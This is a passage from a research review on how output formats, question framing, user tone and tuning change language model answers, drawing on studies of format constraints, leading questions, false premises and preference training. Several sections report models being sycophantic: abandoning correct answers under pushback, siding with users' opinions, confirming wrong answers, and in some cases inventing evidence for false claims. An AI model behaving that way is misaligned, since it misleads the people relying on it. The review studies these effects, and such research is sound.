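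*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from that of the mask. It tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered freely, with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, or with the same request and a mask. If an output didn't parse, the researchers still tried to recover its answer, so that broken formatting wouldn't count as bad reasoning.

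| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Of the total loss of 5.8 points, 4.2 came with the request alone. Masking greatly improved validity and cost only another 1.6 points. Better corrections for masking could therefore recover only a small part of the loss. (Enforced outputs fell short of 100% validity, probably because some ran into the token limit.)

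One likely reason for the loss is that the models wrote less. The structured answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of comparisons, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when their length changed most in either direction. The same pattern appeared with and without a mask.

Lee and colleagues also let the models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second request. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened it in two. Rewriting a free answer had likewise restored most of the lost length when models had to avoid commas. Some two-step results were several points better than the original free answers, so the second request must sometimes do more than recover the accuracy lost to formatting, perhaps by giving the model another chance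 to complete its answer. Hidden reasoning before the answer helped about as often but reduced accuracy in more combinations, 11 of the 72.

The loss was larger in some writing tasks. Asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered an LLM judge's score by 13.7 points, and the two-step method reduced the loss to 6.1 points. Removing the markup before judging still left a loss of 10.1 points, so the symbols alone did not explain the whole drop.

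Recent closed models showed almost no such loss in reasoning accuracy. Without a mask, a format request raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. Four small or fast models can't establish a rule for all closed models, but these results show that a format request doesn't always reduce accuracy.

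GPT-5.4 nano failed badly when a mask enforced formats other than JSON. On mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled answer fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With a JSON mask, it did as well as usual. Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output concentrated on JSON. If so, the mask could force it to write valid XML but could not make up for its limited training in that format.

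A format can also make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked for one-word choices, such as the name of a tree, first in prose and then in a data format. Answers were slightly more predictable on average in the data format, although only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually.

### Is the format itself to blame?

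Some researchers doubt that the format causes the loss in reasoning. Will Kurt repeated the 2024 experiments with better-matched prompts and found that structured generation improved the results. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks, with matched instructions for plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

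Those 48 cases are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 showed an effect of format, and one of those was an improvement. Chance alone would produce about one false positive. The result is good evidence against a large, general drop in GPT-4o's performance, but it doesn't rule out smaller drops or drops on harder tasks. The model already scored 94% or more on three of the tasks, and the schemas had just two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Among several smaller models, seven of 24 combinations showed an effect.

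Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formats do harm when a task already takes a model close to its limits. Fan gave models hard competition mathematics with a demanding JSON schema that required a restatement of the problem, a plan, checked steps and more. As a control, some prompts asked for the same content in ordinary prose:

| Model | Step-by-step answer | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
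|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's large loss seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found none for the same model. Most of the loss came from a 2,048-token limit that cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON replies. With four times as many tokens, the loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. Schema size also mattered. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 55.3% with the detailed schema and 90.3% with a simple one for reasoning and an answer, similar to the one Lee and colleagues used.

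Truncation can't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, because none of its replies reached the limit and a larger limit barely helped. It too scored almost as high with the simple schema (58.3%) as with a free answer (59.0%). JSON syntax by itself therefore did little harm, and the loss came from having to fill many fields while solving the problem. Fan's title is still too strong, because format mattered as well as capacity for both weaker models, which did much better when they gave the same details in prose.

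The evidence on stronger models is less settled. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems in JSON, a drop from 96.2% to 91.0% that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). When Fan later reran Sonnet 4.6 with the detailed schema, it scored 60% and 63% instead of the earlier 93%. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, but the cause is unconfirmed, so it is uncertain whether the format lowers Sonnet's accuracy. Fan tested only requests for a format, not constrained decoding.

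Whether the format let a model reason before answering mattered more than whether it was JSON or XML. GPT-4o solved 58.7% of the problems when the JSON had a reasoning field before the answer, but 17.0% when it had only an answer field. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, which passes values directly to a program, because it sent the values without working through the problem first.

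## How far does the framing of a question change the answer?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the reply still follows the required schema. The size of the change depends largely on whether the new wording suggests an answer. Neutral rewordings usually have small effects, but a question that names an answer, or assumes a false one, can mislead even recent models.

### Measuring a framing gap

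Take two wordings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that leave the relevant facts the same. The framing gap for an answer $a$ is the difference between its probabilities under the two wordings:

$$\Delta P(a) = P(a \mid w_2) - P(a \mid w_1)$$

Suppose the clinic's software sends the note about the patient's cough to a model 40 times. In 20 requests the question is "What caused her cough?", and the model names lisinopril as the cause in 2 replies. In the other 20 the question is "It was the lisinopril, wasn't it?", and the model names the drug in 9. The share of replies naming lisinopril is 0.10 with the first wording and 0.45 with the second, a gap of 0.35. With only 20 replies to each wording, the margin of error is about 0.25, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.60.

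### When is a changed answer an error?

The clearest errors occur when equivalent wordings get different answers. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a deadly disease. Most people chose the programme with a guaranteed result when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but most chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. If a model's recommendation changes in this way, the model is wrong under at least one of the wordings or has no settled answer.

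A leading question, such as "It was the lisinopril, wasn't it?", names an answer without adding any fact about the patient. The note shows the cough began before the lisinopril, so the model should reach the same verdict as before, though it can reasonably spend more of its reply on the drug. If the note had no dates, the doctor's suspicion would count as weak evidence, and a small change in the answer would be fair.

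In a question with a false premise, the user takes a mistake for granted while asking about something else, as in "Which drug should replace the lisinopril that caused her cough?" A model that simply recommends losartan is wrong, because the treatment depends on the premise, which the note contradicts. But a model should accept premises that only the user can know. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Cancer-Myth*, a test of false premises in patients' questions, and their physicians removed some items for this reason. In one type, the model was expected to say that surgery is not the only option, but the patient was already having surgery that doctors had decided on.

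The effect of framing is harder to judge when the user gives a one-sided account. If a patient describes a quarrel with her doctor, the doctor's version would contain different facts, so comparing answers to the two versions does not measure a framing gap. A model can fairly give advice on the assumption that the patient's account is accurate, but it should not treat the doctor's motives as established. If the prompt also contains the full record, however, the facts the user emphasises should not change the conclusion.

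### One vote, described in two ways

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a very large gap between the answers to two descriptions of the same vote. In the vote, everyone chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if B gets less than half the votes.

The first wording describes the risk to the individual. You will survive if you choose A, and die if you choose B but fewer than half of people do. The second describes what happens to the group. If more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. Both wordings include instructions to imagine being a living person and to answer with only "A" or "B".

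Wang and Zhang put each wording to 82 models from 11 families 20 times, which gave 3,280 responses. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% of responses to the second, a framing gap of 0.645. These are the results for some of the families:

| Family | Models | B under the first wording | B under the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
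| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

About 8% of all responses chose neither option, and excluding them widens the gap slightly. Sampling used very little randomness, so the 20 repeats add less evidence than 20 independent samples would, but a gap of this size across 82 models can't be chance.

Whether the change was a mistake is less clear. The second wording leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe, and it doesn't say who is voting, while the first says that every living human must choose. The risk of choosing B also depends on what other people do. If they all read the wording that promises survival for everyone, more of them may choose B, which would make B safer. A model could fairly take that into account. This doesn't excuse every change, because a voter who cares only about surviving has no reason to choose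 B under either wording.

Wang and Zhang warn that their observational study can't establish that alignment methods cause the differences in sensitivity. The model families also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, any of which might contribute to those differences.

### FramingQA

A test with known correct answers can separate harmful changes in a model's answers from harmless ones. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) contains nearly 55,000 questions about 756 cases: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. Specialists in each field set the correct answers. A language model then drafted different wordings of the questions, which the specialists accepted or rejected.

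In one legal case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and doesn't know which office to name. The model must decide which area of law the question belongs to. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues introduce a bias at three levels:

| Level | What the question contains | Example of a misleading version |
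|---|---|---|
| Root | It names an option | "Is this a consumer question?" |
| Propositional | It names no option but cites a fact that points to one | Which category is this, based on the user's dissatisfaction with the store? |
| Global | It does both | Given the user's dissatisfaction with the store, is this a consumer question? |

The second example paraphrases the multiple-choice form. A yes-or-no question has to name an option, so in that format the second and third levels differ only in how the sentence presents the cited fact. The levels are nested because the global one combines the other two.

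Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered questions on law, finance and medicine. They got 55% to 62% of the multiple-choice questions right when the questions were unbiased, 70% to 90% when they were biased towards the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when they were biased towards a wrong one.

The root level gives the cleanest comparison because its questions only name an option. The table shows how often each model answered correctly at this level. The difference between the first two columns is the framing gap for the correct answer. The last column shows how often the model was right on every multiple-choice version of a case, at all three levels.

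| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Gap | Right on every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 | 10.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 | 14.2% |
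| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 | 30.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 31.1% |

The small models mostly agreed with whatever option the question named. Larger models had smaller gaps in every family, and the largest Llama was almost unaffected. This difference is not visible in average accuracy. Across all the multiple-choice versions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 58.8% and Gemma 3 27B scored 58.4%, although Gemma's gap was more than five times as large.

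The consistency figures overstate how much framing changes the models' answers. In the yes-or-no format, no model got every version of even one case right. But each case had about 63 versions, and even a model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would get them all right only 4% of the time. These models answered just 52% to 61% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing, partly because they tended to say "yes" even to negated questions such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" That tendency reflects difficulty with negation as much as with framing. Under a looser test, which counts only the versions that involve the right option and one wrong one, the models were consistent in 1% to 8% of yes-or-no cases and 11% to 44% of multiple-choice cases.

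Kim and colleagues also conclude that models are more robust to a misleading fact alone than to a question that names a wrong option, but the evidence for this is doubtful. With a misleading fact and no named option, every model scored between 67% and 85%, well above its result on neutral questions. A misleading fact shouldn't improve accuracy, so these questions may not have misled the models as intended. The published yes-or-no example is also doubtful. It asks whether the case is a courts question "based on" the user's dissatisfaction with the closed store. The expected answer is "no", presumably because the dissatisfaction isn't what makes it one, so a model that answers "yes" because the category is correct is marked wrong.

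A different model, GPT-4.1 mini, planned the robot's household tasks. On average, the robot completed 56% of a task with the original instructions, 55% when the wording favoured the right plan and 52% when it favoured a wrong one. With both a misleading fact and a misleading instruction, completion fell to 49%. The effect on average performance was small, but the robot fully completed every version of a task in only 3.7% of cases.

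The nine open models had to answer immediately, in 16 tokens or fewer, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning first would have reduced the gaps. It also didn't test any closed models on law, finance or medicine.

### False premises

Closed models that can reason still miss many false premises. In one of the 585 questions in the *Cancer-Myth* test, a breast cancer patient diagnosed five years earlier asks when the knee pain from her chemotherapy will end. Her pain may have another cause, as the patient's cough did in the clinic example. In the first version of the paper, the best model fully corrected 27% of the false premises. In the later version, Zhu and colleagues report that no model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43%.

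These rates don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions. To build the test, the researchers had language models write questions around 994 common myths and kept those where GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to correct the myth. A partial correction also counted as a failure. The newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they still failed on more than half of them.

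A model can answer well in other respects and still fail to correct a false premise in the question. Three cancer physicians rated answers to 25 questions that people had sent to a support charity, without knowing who had written the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those of licensed social workers. Yet in a later test using questions with false premises, GPT-4 Turbo corrected only 15.4% of the premises.

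*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared models' answers to 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises, all from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It reports that the models answered both kinds equally fluently, so a reader could not tell from the style which questions had false premises. When asked directly whether the questions were sound, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the sound ones an average score of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84.

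Most questions in ordinary use don't rest on false premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 real chat questions for *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* and found false premises in about 13. A model that corrects people too readily would therefore often object to something true. In their tests, methods that caught more false premises usually also rejected more true ones.

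How firmly a user asserts a claim also affects the answer. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries of five strengths. From weakest to strongest, the queries were neutral, expressed a tentative belief, took the claim as fact, asked for an article supporting it, or demanded one with evidence. The models agreed more often as the wording grew stronger, whether the claim was true or false. With reasoning switched on, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the highest strength. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11%.

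The two strongest wordings also change the task. Someone who asks for a supporting article may be preparing for a debate, so a one-sided article can be a fair response, but inventing evidence is an error however the request is read. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two open models supported false claims. The models invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always when asked for an article. In 43%, they selected, left out or misrepresented facts to support the claim.

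### How a response frames its subject

All of these tests look for a wrong or changed answer. An answer can also slant a subject through its stance or emphasis, and researchers have fewer ways to measure that. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, built an automated audit called FRANZ and applied it to about 1.1 million responses. They took 376,000 posts from 57 Reddit forums linked to seven countries, on subjects such as family, careers and food. Tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B answered every post, and LLM judges then labelled each answer in four categories:

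| Category | What the judges looked for |
|---|---|
| Cultural positioning | Whether the answer takes the viewpoint of a member of the community or of an outsider |
| Generalising language | Claims that attribute a trait to a whole group |
| Anthropomorphism | Nine cues that make a text seem to come from a person, such as emotion, empathy and validation of the user |
| Conversational maxims | Whether the answer seems genuine, gives the right amount of information, stays relevant and is clear |

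Most answers took an outsider's viewpoint, avoided generalisations and had few human-like cues. The models still differed on identical posts. Ministral took an insider's viewpoint most often, and Gemma's answers were the most validating. In 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic, Ministral generalised most, followed by Gemma and then Llama. All three tended to write too much.

Answers with an insider's viewpoint were also more likely to be labelled empathetic or validating. Pawar and colleagues caution that part of this link may come from the judging, because a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" could count towards both labels, and the same Llama model assigned both. Human checks of 150 answers per category showed that the reliability of the model's labels varied widely. For relevance, one person agreed with them only 51% of the time and another 73%.

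Empathy, validation and length are closer to tone than to what an answer assumes, emphasises or leaves out. By design, the audit does not assess factual correctness, so it would not detect a false assumption or a missing fact. The comment that recommended losartan for the patient's cough could pass in all four categories. The results show that models differ in stance when they answer the same question, but not how often their framing misleads anyone.

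### Rude, friendly and neutral wordings

A change in the user's manner usually has less effect than a suggested answer. The idea that rudeness helps comes mainly from a short paper, *Mind Your Tone* (2025), in which GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly after very rude openings and 80.8% after very polite ones. The difference amounts to two questions. In a larger study with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the test on those 50 questions, and the difference shrank to 0.4 points. They then put 570 exam questions to four models, ten times for each of seven tones. These are the average scores for five of the tones:

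| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Tone changed the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by only one or two points, but changed those of the two cheaper models by 11 to 12 points. No tone was best for all four models. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score and GPT-5 nano its lowest. The largest losses followed extreme openings, such as a threat to destroy the model or several sentences of praise for its wisdom. These openings are also longer than the others, so some of the loss may come from the extra text. The models had to reply with a single letter, so objecting to the threat instead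 of answering would also have lowered the score.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout in six subjects. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for the GPT and Llama models. The effects mostly disappeared when they combined the results across subjects. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 88.70% on 570 questions with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones. The difference was smaller than the variation between runs with the same tone.

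Neutral paraphrases also had little effect in a recent study of choices between a living creature and an object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, described scenes in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to suffer damage. In one, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are both out in the rain, and the model must say which it would move first. Another model paraphrased the 285 questions without changing any facts, and two LLM judges approved 262 of the results. The table shows how often four models chose the living creature:

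| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so the study found no reliable shift. The interval for Jev is too wide to rule out a large shift. Li and colleagues note that other rewordings might have an effect.

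The models did respond when the facts changed. In a smaller set of scenes where the person or animal was in real danger and the object was protected, all nine models in the study chose the living creature in at least 85% of responses.

Adding an argument for one side had a much larger effect than paraphrasing. In a separate experiment with four other models, Li and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning before it decided. A sentence saying that living beings should come before property increased the choice of the creature by 19 to 38 percentage points compared with a neutral sentence. A reminder that the object was in greater danger increased the choice of the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points.

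## Does tuning reduce framing effects or add to them?

Tuning does both. In open models tested after each stage of training, supervised tuning made the models better at keeping a correct answer when a user disputed it, but more likely to echo a user's opinions. Ordinary training does not directly teach models to answer consistently when a question is reworded. Training designed to teach this reduces framing effects, but usually less for kinds of wording that were not in the training data.

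### The missing term in the loss

An ordinary training loss is a sum over separate examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

Each training example pairs one wording of a request, $x_i$, with a response, $y_i$. Suppose the clinic's note appears in training with the question "What caused her cough?" but never with "It was the lisinopril, wasn't it?" Two models might answer the neutral question identically, but only one blames lisinopril more often when asked the leading question. Both can have the same loss on the training example, so training does not favour the model that answers both questions consistently.

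The later stages have the same gap. Preference training compares two responses, but both answer the same prompt, and a checker scores each output on its own. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the missing term in a general form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

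Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ can be two wordings of the request $x$, $f_\theta$ is whatever should stay the same (such as the answer or the model's internal activations), and $d$ measures the difference.

A model can still become consistent without this term. If it learns to check the dates in a note, it will answer both questions about the cough correctly. But correct examples can also teach the wrong rule. Africa and Mani trained models on problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks if it is right. In every training example the user was right and the model confirmed the answer, so agreeing with the user fitted the data as well as checking the arithmetic did. Models trained this way often confirmed wrong answers too, though Africa and Mani left out the runs in which this did not happen.

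### Do preference judgements reward agreement?

A user's opinion can act as a framing. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measured how often eight models protected a user's self-image when giving advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases and accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses. Accepting a user's framing is sometimes right, so the 90% is not an error rate. The study also found that preference datasets implicitly reward this behaviour.

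The idea that human judgements cause sycophancy comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The paper used a regression on comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness to find which features of a response predicted that people would prefer it. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. The data also favoured truthful responses, so the two preferences conflicted when a user was wrong.

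Agreement is only a fault when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

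| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was modest overall and often largest where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena users, however, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

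Even a modest preference can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, when one response was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.355 in the Bradley–Terry score. For the usual reinforcement-learning objective, with a reward $r$ and a penalty $\beta$ on drift, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

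If $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.355 multiplies the odds of an agreeable response by about 35, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 97% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds rise only 1.4-fold. Real training stops short of this optimum, and responses differ in more than agreement, but the calculation shows that training can amplify a small bias in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence of such amplification was mostly observational and did not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

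Rewarding a pleasant manner can also increase agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama against LLM judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect than the judges' instructions, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

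### Sycophancy after each training stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of tuning, with three kinds of test. In one, a user disputed a correct answer in mathematics or medicine with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. Another had the user describe their beliefs and ask which of two opinions the model supported, so a model choosing at random would side with the user about half the time. The third was an average of scores from ELEPHANT. All figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy:

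| Behaviour | Model | Base | Supervised tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
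| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Supervised tuning improved all three models' ability to defend a correct answer by 8 to 18 points. It also increased how often they sided with users' opinions by 8 to 20 points and raised their social scores by 27 to 35 points. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

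Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. That seems right for these models, with two qualifications. OLMo's agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 12 points in its final stage, when it was trained against a checker, so later stages can matter. Supervised examples also often come from other assistants that have had preference training, so human judgements may still be an indirect source of sycophancy.

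The jump in social sycophancy may be largely a change of tone, because only one of the four scores in that average measures whether the model accepts a user's premise. The others measure emotional validation and indirect wording. The comparison with the base models is also rough, since they had a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of a chat template and only their coherent replies counted.

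### Human-like biases before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned models on classic psychology experiments. One tests the certainty effect. The model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second pair multiplies both chances by four, and the $4,000 option has the higher expected value in both pairs, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 when it is certain. Another tests belief bias, the tendency to find an argument more logical when its conclusion is believable. Models judged arguments of the same form, some about diamonds and gems and others about invented things called "zint" and "thade".

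These are close relatives of framing effects, not pure rewordings, because the certainty test also changes the odds. The bias score is the share of answers that chose a target option in the loaded version minus the share that chose it in the neutral version:

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
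| DaVinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 (with RLHF) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction-tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The scores rose with tuning in every model family, though not every increase was statistically significant. Results were more mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product changes the choice between two others. Flan-T5 and Mistral became more biased without RLHF, so human preference judgements cannot be the only cause.

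A low bias score does not necessarily mean that a base model reasons well, because a model that can barely do the task cannot show much bias. In the decoy test, DaVinci almost always picked whichever option came last, so the content of the options could hardly influence its choice. Among the three GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias. The researchers also took the base models' choices from the probabilities of the listed answers, but mostly had the tuned models write out their answers.

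One result suggests that tuning may bring out a bias that the base model already has. When the prompt included a few unrelated examples of choices, the base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low.

### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested where such biases come from. Two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were each trained separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. Models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from tuning, while models with the same base should have similar biases, whatever their tuning data, if the biases come from pretraining.

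The researchers scored each tuned model on 32 biases and treated the scores as coordinates, so that they could measure the distance between any two models:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models with the same base were noticeably closer together, while grouping by tuning data was only slightly better than grouping at random. The pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The groups still overlapped considerably, so the base model is not the only influence. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers more than the training text. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights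 instead of the whole network, and the resulting scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

This result does not contradict the 2023 study. The swap shows why tuned models differ from one another, but it can't show whether tuning raises bias in general, because every model compared was tuned. An effect common to both datasets would move all the models in the same direction and leave the distances between them unchanged. Together, the studies suggest that tuning makes biases visible and that the base model largely determines which ones appear. But tuning doesn't always make bias more human-like. In OLMo, it moved the certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 and belief bias on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, the opposite of the human pattern, while belief bias on invalid arguments rose to 0.53.

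### Telling a model to ignore the framing

The easiest remedy is an instruction, but Szeider (2026) found in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* that it often fails. Four models tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they had to rate their "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that was described as clearing their internal state but had no effect on the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used the tool, and the tool's description was enough to cause the drop.

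Szeider then told the models that this language was cosmetic and that they should report only whether submissions were succeeding. The ratings still fell by about 1.1 points for Grok 4 and by at least as much as before for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too seldom for a reliable comparison. The experiment measured models' reports about themselves, which may be easier to sway than answers to factual questions.

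Asking a model to work through the opposite framing seems to help more. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied pairs such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". They define framing disparity as the difference between a model's average bias on positively and negatively worded prompts:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \mathrm{Bias}(P^+) - \mathrm{Bias}(P^-)$$

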